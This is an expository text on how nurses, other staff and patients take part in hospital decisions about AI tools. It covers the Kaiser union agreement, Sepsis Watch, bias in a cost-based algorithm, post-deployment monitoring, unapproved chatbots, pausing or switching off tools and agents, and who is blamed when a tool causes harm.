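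## Nurses, other staff and patients in decisions about AI

A doctor who distrusts an AI tool can often ignore it, and specialty societies can lobby against it. Nurses, technicians and call-centre staff have less freedom to refuse such tools, and patients may not know the tools exist. Hospitals still depend on the cooperation of these staff and patients, because an alert is useless if no nurse acts on it and an AI scribe cannot record a patient who objects.

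### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

In November 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a machine learning model from its own health system, in the emergency department. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, examines how staff responded to it. The model's scores went to a nurse from the rapid response team, which helps with patients who are deteriorating, rather than straight to the emergency doctors. The nurse watched the scores on a tablet, read the records of the patients at highest risk and phoned the doctor.

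The hard part for the nurses was phoning the doctor. The nurse was usually elsewhere in the hospital, had not seen the patient and was raising a possible diagnosis with someone whose job was to diagnose. The nurses learned to choose when to call, to collect the facts a doctor would ask for, and to offer the score as information, not an instruction. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", meaning mending the routines and relationships that a new technology disrupts.

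A test of the model's accuracy would not measure this work, so a hospital that copied the software without the nurses might get much worse results. Duke had at least given the job to a named team. The study shows that nurses had knowledge the developers needed, but it covers one hospital and relies on interviews and observation, so it cannot show how many alerts doctors would have ignored without the nurses' tact.

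Hospitals can easily overlook this kind of knowledge even when they consult nurses. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Hagland (2026) interviews Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, who distinguishes nurses trained in informatics from nurses who do the work the AI affects. An informatics nurse can explain how an alert travels through the EHR, while a triage nurse can explain what happens when it arrives halfway through a patient's assessment. Goettl also points out that ambient scribes require nurses to say aloud things they normally just do, and that in a child's room the software has to tell the patient from the family.

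### What nurses know about the rules

Nurses can hardly influence an AI policy if they do not know it exists. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, surveyed 1,136 practising American nurses in June and early July 2026. Of these, 47% said their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, 32.5% said it did not and 20.5% did not know. Half had received formal training on AI tools, and most of the others wanted it. On average, the nurses rated their supervisors' support at 3.42 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral.

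About 65% of the nurses surveyed had used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT for work in the past year. Each extra point of supervisor support was associated with 42% higher odds of use, after adjustment for role, training and other factors. For a nurse with a 65% chance of using AI, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 73%. Nurses who did not know whether a policy existed had 38% lower odds of using AI than those who said there was none. Carter suggests that hospitals should look at how they communicate their policies, but it is just as likely that nurses who never use AI have no reason to find out whether a policy exists. Carter accepts that a survey taken at one time cannot show which causes the other.

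The 65% is probably too high for American nurses as a whole. Carter recruited from a commercial online panel, whose paid members may be unusually comfortable with software, and did not weight the answers to match the workforce. Managers made up 15.9% of the sample but 7.3% of nurses in a 2024 national survey, and advanced practice nurses made up 19.3% of the sample but 10.8% of nurses in the national survey. Both groups used AI more than bedside nurses did. Some answers also look unreliable, because forty nurses reported using AI for clinical tasks at least weekly after saying that they had not used it for work in the past year. Carter attributes this to one question having no time limit, but someone who uses AI weekly has presumably used it within the past year.

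None of the four workplace conditions in Carter's analysis concerns staff influence over decisions about AI. A hospital could have a well-known policy, good training, helpful supervisors and supportive management, and still have written the policy without consulting any nurses. The main ways for staff to influence these decisions are seats on committees, union bargaining and, in some countries, a legal right to share in making them.

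### Seats on committees

Of the ways to give staff and patients a say in decisions about AI, a committee seat is the easiest for a hospital to offer and to take back. It is worth little if the committee cannot refuse a tool, and it matters who holds it. Tobar (2026) argues in *Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Management* that nurse leaders should help oversee AI because they know how software changes affect daily work on a ward. They do know this, but nurse managers are also responsible for staffing and performance. If a tool sets rotas or measures nurses' speed, managers and bedside nurses may well want different things from it, so one cannot simply speak for the other.

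Several large American health systems say they involve staff in decisions about AI. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, reports that workers at Kaiser Permanente, HCA Healthcare and the Mayo Clinic are shaping AI investments and the design of tools. HCA's chief transformation officer says in a KFF interview, *AI at Scale* (2026), that the for-profit hospital chain brings in clinicians and nurses from the beginning "as end users". In 2024 Mayo partnered with Epic and the scribe company Abridge to develop an ambient scribe for nurses.

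Helping to design a tool is different from helping to decide whether the hospital should have it. An end user can report a misplaced button, but by then somebody else has chosen the problem and the product. In *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) criticise employers generally for involving workers this late. In their evidence from Kaiser, a non-profit insurer and care provider with more than 240,000 employees, participants in contract talks described tools that Kaiser had bought or introduced before workers could comment, and cases in which it had asked for comments and not used them.

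A seat in decisions about AI also does not protect staff who use it to object. MedCity News' *Kaiser Nurses Protest CEO’s AHA Appearance Over AI Concerns* (2026) reports that a former research operations director sued Mayo in July 2026, alleging that it had demoted and fired her for repeatedly warning that AI projects were cutting corners on patient privacy and safety. The claim is unproven. HCA or Mayo could show that staff influence decisions by publishing a list of the tools it had dropped or changed because they objected.

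### The Kaiser agreement

Union bargaining can turn a promise of consultation into a contract. In August 2025 Kaiser agreed an AI clause with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff. Kochan and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched the talks, in which 17 representatives from each side met for more than 150 hours. This is the core of what they agreed:

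| Subject | What the agreement requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | AI must "complement clinical judgment and professional practice" | People can intervene "as appropriate" |
| Employees' input | Kaiser will incorporate it into "the AI and technology lifecycle" | The stages "may include" identifying the problem, so none is guaranteed |
| Monitoring of staff | Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice, of any new AI technology" for this purpose | The union need not consent, and disputes go through local contracts |
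| National task force | Five union and five management members discuss AI that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets | It makes recommendations and has no veto |

The vague wording reflects disagreements between unions and managers. The unions wanted workers involved from the "inception" of a project, when managers decide which problem to solve. Managers replied that ideas start in many places, that nobody could say when inception occurred, and that the word would lead to many grievances. For some tools, they thought workers could realistically join only once planning for the tool's introduction began. They also argued that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for decisions, which would protect those clinicians' right to overrule AI. Union members asked about staff without a licence, so the phrase "professional practice" was added to cover them.

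Managers rejected two more concrete requests. They would not give the unions seats on existing technology committees, saying that these discuss finances and confidential matters and require technical knowledge. They also said that an inventory of Kaiser's AI tools might not be feasible, since its regions and units buy their own. The second answer is more worrying, because a union cannot comment on a tool it has never heard of, and without an inventory Kaiser's own managers would struggle to check that all their tools still work.

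Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark but concede that its statement of values contains no clear, enforceable guardrails. They are sympathetic observers, since before the talks Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers, and both could comment on a draft of the report. Still, managers began the talks by saying that existing arrangements were enough and ended by accepting a joint task force and a plan for the more than 3,500 teams of front-line staff and managers to propose uses of AI. The task force had to be set up within 120 days after members ratified their contracts in March 2026, so it has had little time to influence a purchase.

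The Alliance's unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck again for four weeks in early 2026, but both strikes were mainly about pay and came after the AI text was settled. An older agreement that protects staff from layoffs when technology changes may matter more to workers who fear for their jobs. Kaiser and its unions have had this agreement since the early years of their partnership, which began in 1997. Kochan and colleagues think this is why negotiators spent so little time on job losses in the AI talks.

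### Disputes outside the agreement

The clause does not cover the more than 25,000 Kaiser nurses in the California Nurses Association, who are negotiating their own contract. According to The Almanac, they planned to picket 22 Kaiser sites on 1 September 2026 to demand safe staffing and a role in decisions about testing and introducing AI. About a dozen had protested in Denver in July while Kaiser's chief executive, Greg Adams, addressed a hospital conference. He told the audience that Kaiser was committed to involving nurses. Terah Deason, a nurse on the union's bargaining team, told MedCity News that AI could be very useful but that nurses should determine when and how to use it.

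Some of the disputed tools monitor nurses. Seven current and former nurses who answer Kaiser's advice lines told the news site CalMatters (republished by Piedmont Exedra) that managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes. They also said that software predicted each day whether they were being unproductive and that AI had rated their empathy and tone of voice. A nurse who spends 20 minutes with a frightened caller may be doing the job well. Seven accounts are too few to show how common such monitoring is, but under the Alliance's clause a union would at least learn of a new tool of this kind.

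Up to 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health clinicians in California joined a one-day strike over AI, according to Newser's *Mental Health Staffs Walk Out Over AI Policies*. Their union says Kaiser has moved the first screening of patients from licensed clinicians to phone operators and an AI-powered online questionnaire, which could miss people at high risk of harming themselves.

Other unions have begun to win contract terms on AI. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh gained AI protections in a contract they ratified in October 2026. They had voted overwhelmingly to authorise a strike, though staffing was a major issue (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*).

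A case in New York will test how well such terms protect nurses. Nurses at Montefiore in the Bronx took part in a citywide strike early in 2026, and their union says it won protections against AI. By July Montefiore was moving to cut 12 nursing posts, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), which argues that the contract never offered meaningful protection. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reports that the work is going to Datavant, a company known for its heavy use of AI, and that the union considers this a breach. Both outlets are partisan. They agree about the job cuts but disagree about whether the contract forbids them, which an arbitrator could settle.

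### Works councils in Germany

German law gives staff a stronger position on some tools. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees of most private companies can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to software that can do such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can call in an expert at the employer's cost without first proving that it needs one. Public and church-run hospitals have staff councils under separate laws, with different rights.

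A tool that rated nurses' empathy would need a German works council's consent. The Alliance's unions would only receive notice of it, and a nurse on an ordinary committee could only argue against it. A sepsis alert would probably also need the works council's consent if it recorded which nurse responded and how quickly.

The council's right depends on whether software can monitor employees, not on whether it is safe for patients. A council might be able to block an accurate alert because it keeps logs, but have no equivalent power over an inaccurate alert that keeps none. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company had no access to the data and so could not monitor them. In practice, a council that can delay a tool can also ask for training or a better workflow in return for its agreement.

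### What hospitals ask patients

Patients have no union and nothing like a works council. Hospitals can involve them by giving them a seat on a panel, telling them that AI is in use, or asking for their consent. A patient on a panel can influence the choice of tool for everyone. A patient who is told that AI is in use can only ask questions or go elsewhere. A patient whose consent the hospital needs can refuse, but only on their own behalf.

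A single patient among a dozen experts may find it hard to contribute, particularly if the papers arrive the night before. Citizens' juries give participants more time to prepare. In 2019, researchers in England brought together two juries of 18 members of the public, who heard from experts over several days before considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or explainable. The jurors generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to recipients, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A hospital that only put up a notice in the waiting room would not have learned this, and might have wrongly assumed that patients always want an explainable model.

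Most patients want to be told when AI is used in their care. Jodyn Platt and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 American adults in 2023 and reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024 that roughly 63% said it was "very true" that they wanted to be notified. Only about 5% said it was not true at all. Agreeing takes no effort, so the survey does not show how many would read a notice. Far more people have also used AI themselves since then, which may have changed their views.

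Hospitals also have a reason not to tell patients that they use AI. When Joanna Cavalier and colleagues showed members of Duke's patient advisory group replies to patients' messages, the members slightly preferred those drafted by AI, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had drafted them. Most were still satisfied, which is a reason to disclose, since a patient who found out later would probably mind more.

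Patients can only meaningfully consent to an AI tool if they have a real alternative. They can refuse an ambient scribe because the doctor can type the note, but they cannot sensibly refuse a sepsis score that runs on every record in the hospital, and a nurse who had to switch it off for one patient might make that patient less safe. Kaiser's principles for AI call for "patient awareness and consent whenever possible", which allows for this difference but lets Kaiser decide what is possible. Patient seats on the governance panel matter more for tools that patients cannot refuse individually, because the panel is their only chance to object before the tool goes live.

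Even where consent is simple, the record of it may be false, and a consent statement written by software is not evidence that anyone asked the patient. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that a clinic had used an ambient scribe to record an appointment without asking, and that the notes wrongly stated that the patient had agreed.

### When cost stood in for need

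One algorithm used healthcare costs as a measure of illness and so underestimated how ill Black patients were, which shows what can happen when nobody represents the people a tool affects. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White one, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme with extra nurses and appointments, and patients who scored above a threshold were enrolled automatically. Health systems applied algorithms of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

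At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally ill patients had an equal chance of selection, the Black share of those chosen automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The fault lay in the makers' decision to have the algorithm predict costs. It might still have passed an ordinary test for bias, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

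*Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers*, the interview study of 13 American centres, found the same gap in governance. Most participants who discussed equity looked for bias in a model's data or in its accuracy for different groups. Fewer asked, as the reviewers of the double-booking model had, what would happen to patients once staff acted on a model's output. One centre did both. Its data scientists worked with the health equity office, checked whether inputs such as postcodes were standing in for race, and asked whether poor results for one group reflected a real difference in health or the way the health system treated that group.

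Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company that made the algorithm, and a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. California's attorney general later opened an inquiry into racial bias in health care algorithms. Hospitals were slower to act, and about three years after the 2019 paper, few of the centres in the interview study had made equity a priority. More hospitals now test for bias, but these tests do not necessarily cover whether the algorithm predicts the right thing.

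A patient on the committee could have asked what the score measured, and one who had struggled to get appointments might have doubted that low spending meant good health. That might not have been enough to catch the error, since it took researchers with access to thousands of records to show the size of the problem and find a remedy.

### Token consultation and expert decision

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on public policy, ranked forms of public participation on a ladder. She described as tokenism informing people, consulting them and letting them advise while officials keep the right to decide. Kaiser's task force and most patient seats meet that definition. The label fits the patient seats better, because a hospital that ignores patients' advice usually loses nothing. It is too harsh for the task force, since Kaiser's unions can strike and already have a contract that protects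 jobs.

Consultation that changes nothing also wears out the people who run it. Kaiser managers privately told Kochan and colleagues that they saw little value in some existing joint committees, while union members suspected that the managers simply didn't want new ones.

There is a serious case for leaving decisions to experts. Nurses on a busy ward have little time to study a model, and a committee that must hear everyone will take longer to approve a useful tool. Staff can also be wrong about a tool's overall effect. Kaiser nurses complained in 2024 that an alert for deteriorating patients gave erroneous warnings and missed people who were declining, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care* (2024). 404 Media reported that Kaiser had estimated the alert saved 500 lives a year. The complaint and the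 estimate can both be true. The estimate is Kaiser's own, but if it is even roughly right, letting staff remove the alert would have been a grave mistake.

The unions at Kaiser answered that early involvement saves time, because workers spot problems before they cost the organisation money. Managers in the talks partly agreed. Nobody there measured whether it did save time, but the argument is plausible for the kind of fault Goettl describes, and weaker for questions such as whether a model's sensitivity is 60% or 40%.

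Experts should therefore settle how accurate a tool is, while staff and patients should have real influence over its purpose, how much extra work is acceptable and who bears the consequences of its mistakes. Those are questions of value on which data scientists have no special authority, and fair procedure requires reasons that the people affected could accept. A hospital could ask staff and patients about them before it chooses a product, answer each objection in writing, and publish a list of the tools it changed or dropped as a result. Kaiser already has a database of its front-line teams' projects, which Kochan and colleagues would like to include stalled ideas as well as successful ones. If the hospital's list were still empty after two years, an outsider could read the objections and judge whether they had been weak or the hospital had not listened.

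## Monitoring, unapproved use and switching a tool off

Even a tool that staff and patients helped to choose can get worse after it goes live, because the patients, routines and software around it change. Engineers call this drift. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of Epic's first sepsis model, whose alerts rose by 43% across 24 US hospitals within three weeks of the first Covid-19 case. The hospitals had about a third fewer patients than before, so the number of alerts per patient more than doubled. The paper presents this as drift, but the count alone does not prove it. Hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. Checking this required someone to read the patients' records.

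Peter Embi of Vanderbilt University coined the word "algorithmovigilance" for this work, by analogy with the systems that track side effects of drugs already on the market. Embi's (2025) definition includes understanding and preventing harm as well as detecting it.

### Who watches, and what they look at

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend that the team proposing a tool write its monitoring plan before launch, including the limits at which somebody must act. Their Duke University white paper, *AI Safety in Health Systems*, was published in March and draws on a workshop and conversations with health systems. They say each tool needs a clinical owner who knows the work it affects and a technical owner who knows the software, even if the hospital bought it. A separate governance team, with different members where possible, should oversee them, because people who campaigned for a tool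 are seldom the first to say it has failed.

Measuring a tool's accuracy can take weeks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists signals that are available sooner, such as the number of alerts, clusters of cases in which clinicians overruled the tool, IT complaints and near misses. Senior clinicians and safety staff would review these weekly or monthly, and again after any incident, sudden change or software update. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out that reviewers also need separate figures for different groups of patients.

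Figures on how often clinicians overrule a tool are hard to interpret. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a test at two NHS sites of a platform that tracks how often radiologists agree with AI their hospitals have bought. Leeds Teaching Hospitals, which took part, reports that clinicians at one site accepted the AI's output with too little scrutiny. But close agreement could also mean that the AI is accurate, so someone has to read a sample of scans independently before concluding that staff are at fault.

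Duke's health system added an AI flag to the form staff use to report safety problems. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, alongside the tool's two owners. Staff can also report lesser problems, such as an awkward workflow, and leaders see the trends on a dashboard. The flag adds little work, but it depends on the person filling in the form knowing that AI was involved, so a nurse who does not realise that a model sorted the worklist will leave the box empty. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works in the Duke programme, do not report how many incidents staff have flagged or how many tools Duke has paused as a result.

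### An invented monitoring rule

Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients a month, of whom 6% develop sepsis. Its committee approved an alert that catches 60% of these cases, and one alert in five is right. The hospital should then see about 360 alerts a month, of which 72 are right. Its rule might look like this:

| What the hospital checks | How often | Limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 admissions (normally 18) | Weekly | Above 27 or below 9 | The technical owner looks for a data or software fault within two days |
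| Correct alerts in a random 100 (normally 20) | Monthly | 11 or fewer | The clinical owner changes the threshold or pauses the tool within a week |
| Alerts that nobody opens within an hour | Monthly | More than a quarter | The clinical owner asks the ward why |
| Share of sepsis cases caught in each patient group (normally 60%) | Every six months, using a year's cases | 10 points below normal in any group | The committee decides whether to keep the tool |
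| Serious harm to which the alert may have contributed | As it happens | One case | The senior nurse or doctor on duty may pause the tool at once, and only the committee can restart it |

The limit of 11 allows for chance variation. If one alert in five is still right, a random sample of 100 alerts will contain 11 or fewer correct ones in only about 1.3% of months, so the hospital would investigate without cause about once in six or seven years. If the true share has halved to one in ten, the check will detect the fall in about 70% of months. A limit of 15 would detect it in 96% of months, but would also raise a false alarm about one month in eight.

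The weekly check uses alerts per admission because a raw count can mislead. In 2020 the count rose by 43%, which would have stayed within a 50% limit even though alerts per patient more than doubled.

### Why hospitals neglect monitoring

In the invented hospital, a clinician who spends five minutes on each of the 100 records needs just over eight hours a month. Twenty such tools would take up a full-time post, and hospitals rarely budget for this work. At a meeting of about 50 health system executives, academics and sponsors in Los Angeles in July 2026, one leader described software that moves urgent scans up the radiologists' list. The tools worked, but they brought permanent training and compliance costs that were not in the business case, according to Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026).

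It is also often unclear which department is responsible for an AI tool, since cardiology, imaging and IT may each run their own. Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, says in DiMe's *Beyond Deployment* that "often, nobody actually owns it". A central team may have the data but not know the ward, and the ward may have no data scientist. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) gives developers the job of tracking drift while the hospital watches how staff use the product. That division is sensible, but a hospital should not assume that the developer is doing its share. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

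The hardest problem is that a tool changes the data used to judge it. Suppose 20 of the 100 alerts in the monthly sample are right, but prompt antibiotics stop nine of those patients from meeting the definition of sepsis. The records then show only 11 correct alerts, and the hospital may pause the tool because its success has made it look inaccurate. Changes in the data can also make the tool look better than it is, which was a risk in the live study of Epic's second version. Reviewers can reduce both errors by reading the notes and judging whether each alert was reasonable when it appeared. Hiding the alert for a random share of patients would give a cleaner comparison, but this is hard to justify if staff believe the alert saves lives.

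Vanderbilt has tried to address the problem of ownership by sending everything that contains AI, including research and office software, through one process. It also built a monitoring system called VAMOS, in which staff set limits for accuracy, drift, fairness and responses to alerts, and can then investigate a change, correct the model or pause it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. Vanderbilt has released the system as open source so that hospitals can learn from each other. If a hospital with more Hispanic patients finds that a model fails for those patients, other hospitals could act before they had enough cases of their own to detect the problem.

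Rose gives a hypothetical example of a problem that accuracy figures would miss. If a model designed for intensive care patients also shows its kidney scores for outpatients, a doctor might be falsely reassured by a low score and delay treatment. The model's accuracy on intensive care patients would not change. Rose also warns that a dashboard achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. These accounts come from Vanderbilt's own staff, and they don't show how often a warning has led to a pause.

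### Updates that bring in new AI

Monitoring covers only tools the hospital knows about, and an upgrade can add AI to existing software without the committee noticing. Jennifer McCaney, UCLA Health's chief innovation officer, told the Los Angeles meeting that nearly every product a health system buys will soon contain an AI model that changes on the vendor's schedule. Finance and personnel systems are particularly easy to miss, since few people think of them as medical. McCaney does not believe any health system can monitor all these models, and expects hospitals to choose vendors partly for how well the vendors monitor their own products.

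That would give vendors still more responsibility for judging themselves. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to require notice of any change that could affect patients' safety, keep a searchable inventory of clinical AI tools, and repeat the review when a tool changes enough to warrant it. A hospital could also require in the contract that new AI features arrive switched off, so that the vendor has to ask for a decision.

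### Unapproved chatbots

Staff can also bring in AI themselves. In December 2025 Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of clinical reference software, surveyed more than 500 clinicians and administrators at American hospitals and health systems. About 40% had come across unapproved AI tools at work, and nearly one in five had used one. Some people will not admit to breaking a rule, so actual use may be higher. Wolters Kluwer sells AI that competes with free chatbots, which gives it a reason to draw attention to the problem. In the survey mentioned earlier, two thirds of hospital doctors reported unapproved use, but they worked at institutions that offered no approved tool, which may explain much of the difference between the two surveys.

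Many health organisations have not told staff which uses of AI are allowed. In another Wolters Kluwer survey, summarised by HIStalk, 46% of nurses reported using generative AI at work, and most said their organisation had no formal AI policy or training.

The clearest case is OpenEvidence, a free chatbot that answers clinicians' medical questions from published research. Vishal Patel and colleagues counted 271 million queries from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. About 52% concerned a decision about a particular patient, according to Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026). Surgeons asked about non-surgical topics in 70% of their queries, and they are less likely to spot a wrong answer on those topics. The count does not show how many of these clinicians had their employer's permission to use the chatbot.

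Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence after it found that a doctor had entered information from more than 100 patients' records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). The chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections to the block. The doctor may have had good clinical reasons, but the patients had no say in whether a company received their data.

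### Bans or approved alternatives

Other hospitals have dealt with the same chatbot differently. MaineHealth could not agree a privacy contract with OpenEvidence, so it shows staff a warning not to enter patient data before letting them continue. The warning, *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*, explains that an agreement between the company and an individual clinician does not cover MaineHealth's data. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) put the chatbot inside its EHR in March 2026, where staff use their normal log-ins. UTMB (2026) reports strong growth in use since then, but does not say whether staff stopped using other chatbots.

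Nasim Eftekhari, the chief AI and analytics officer at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, told the Los Angeles meeting that telling doctors to stop using unapproved tools works only if the approved tool is "as good or better". City of Hope hopes to bring 80% to 90% of scattered AI use onto one approved platform. Nobody seems to have compared hospitals that ban chatbots with hospitals that replace them with approved tools. Replacement may also have limits. The people at the meeting help to run governance, and most had an approved AI tool at work. Almost all preferred another one at home, and almost all said they would be tempted to use their favourite at work if they could get away with it.

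A ban makes most sense when it is narrow. Staff can understand a rule against entering patient data into any tool the hospital has no contract for, and managers can defend it. A rule against looking up a drug interaction might leave the patient worse off. The hospital can enforce the rule on patient data from the first day, even before an approved tool is ready.

Approval also benefits the vendor. On 4 December 2026 OpenEvidence offered to connect its chatbot to the EHR of any US hospital for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer includes a privacy agreement with the institution (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*), which could remove MaineHealth's objection if the terms are acceptable. But the company won over the doctors first, so committees are now reviewing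 a product that their colleagues already rely on and would resist losing. OpenEvidence has earned much of its money from advertising, so a committee should ask whether adverts will appear beside the answers.

### Tools that staff build themselves

With AI that writes code, a nurse or a pharmacist can now make software without the IT department. Casey Sansale, a product manager at Oracle, told a conference in 2026 that AI could help someone build an application in a day (Josephson, 2026, *AI governance has to follow the work*). A pharmacist who builds a dose calculator probably understands the problem better than any vendor. But other people may not have tested it, and colleagues could still be using it a year after the pharmacist has left.

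Judy Molenaar, chief information security officer of the electronic prescribing network Surescripts, described telling staff which models they may use, for what, and in which computing environment. This is more useful than telling them to use AI responsibly. A hospital could let anyone experiment with invented data, but require a tool to be registered and have a named owner before a second person uses it on real patients. There are no good figures yet on how common it is for staff to build their own tools, so the hospital would have to ask them.

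### Agents that act in hospital systems

An agent can change something before anyone has read its output. It may also work through several steps, where one mistake leads to another. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only about 90% of the time. There is little evidence on how agents perform in care. Most of the agents that Xu and colleagues catalogued had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and none had evidence from a randomised trial.

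The first safeguard is to limit what an agent is permitted to do. Sansale's example was an agent that handles referrals, the letters that send a patient to a specialist. The hospital can separately permit it to read the letter, suggest a clinic, put the patient in a queue or alter the record. UCHealth in Colorado lets agents do administrative work but gives them no access to ordering drugs or tests, according to an article republished by Awesome Capital (2026). It also keeps full logs and has an immediate "kill switch". Agents start in a mode much like a silent test and are given autonomy once they have proved accurate. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) likewise describes autonomy as a matter of degree.

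How much autonomy an AI agent has should depend on whether staff can undo its actions. They can restore a cancelled appointment if nobody else has taken the slot, but they cannot unsend a message wrongly telling a patient that a biopsy was clear. An agent that makes 500 bookings a day with a 1% error rate will get 35 wrong in a week, so a weekly check would come late for most of those patients. The hospital could cap the number of bookings an agent makes before somebody checks a sample.

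Each agent also needs a named owner and its own log-in. If an agent cancels an appointment under a nurse's account, the log will show that the nurse cancelled it, and investigators may spend days questioning the wrong person.

### Who switches a tool off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan hospital's governing committee for clinical AI took Epic's sepsis model out of use after the pandemic set off a run of spurious alerts, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Neither the vendor nor a regulator forced the decision. Michigan was relying on sepsis alerts again by the time it adopted Epic's second version, so withdrawal need not be permanent.

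More recently, executives have often made the decision to withdraw a tool. According to *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026), Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of AI for its cancer registry, the database of cancer cases, when accuracy levelled off near 80%. Staff would have had to check every entry, because they could not tell which fifth was wrong. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), technology leaders describe dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own products had made redundant. Epic can therefore lead health organisations to drop a competitor's tool by offering a product that does the same job.

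A committee should decide whether to start using a tool, but a single person on duty should be able to pause it. In the invented hospital, the alert catches 72 cases a month, so if it were paused for a day, two or three patients would miss an early warning, and staff would notice some of them anyway. A faulty alert left running until the next monthly meeting could do much more harm. The rule allows staff to pause a tool only in cases of serious harm and leaves the longer decision to the committee. These limits address the worry managers may have that a nurse will pause a tool out of irritation.

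Health IT leaders now plan how to switch a tool off before they launch it, as Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. Joyce and colleagues also want a substitute workflow ready, so that care continues while the tool is down. This is difficult if the hospital has already cut the staff who used to do the work. A hospital that replaced its booking clerks with an agent cannot switch the agent off unless somebody else can answer the phones. Before managers cut those posts, the committee should ask how many people the hospital would need to run the service without the tool, and who would pay to keep them.

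## Who answers for harm

When an AI tool contributes to an injury, the patient may want an explanation, an apology or compensation, and these may have to come from different parties. The vendor built the tool, the organisation chose it and designed the workflow, and a clinician signed the report. The clinician is the easiest to identify because their signature is in the record, but they often had the least say over the tool.

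### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control. The manual of an ordinary machine describes what it will do, so an operator who accepts the manual also accepts responsibility for normal use, and the manufacturer answers for faults. If a machine goes on learning while people use it, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over some harms to be fairly blamed for them, and called this the responsibility gap.

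Matthias gives the example of software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms, which can cause a healthy person great distress and expense. Matthias thought the programmer could not justly be blamed for these false alarms. But the programmer knew they would happen and chose to accept them, even without knowing which patients would be affected. A hospital makes the same kind of choice when it sets the threshold of a sepsis alert, and it can justify the error rate even though it cannot foresee each error. Most AI devices in hospitals also do not keep learning once in use, so the responsibility gap there is probably narrower than Matthias feared.

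*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator tank. Misled by other readings, the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that public blame largely stopped with them.

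The responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, while the moral crumple zone concerns who is actually blamed. Both can apply to the same accident if nobody is clearly at fault but the radiologist who signed the report is blamed.

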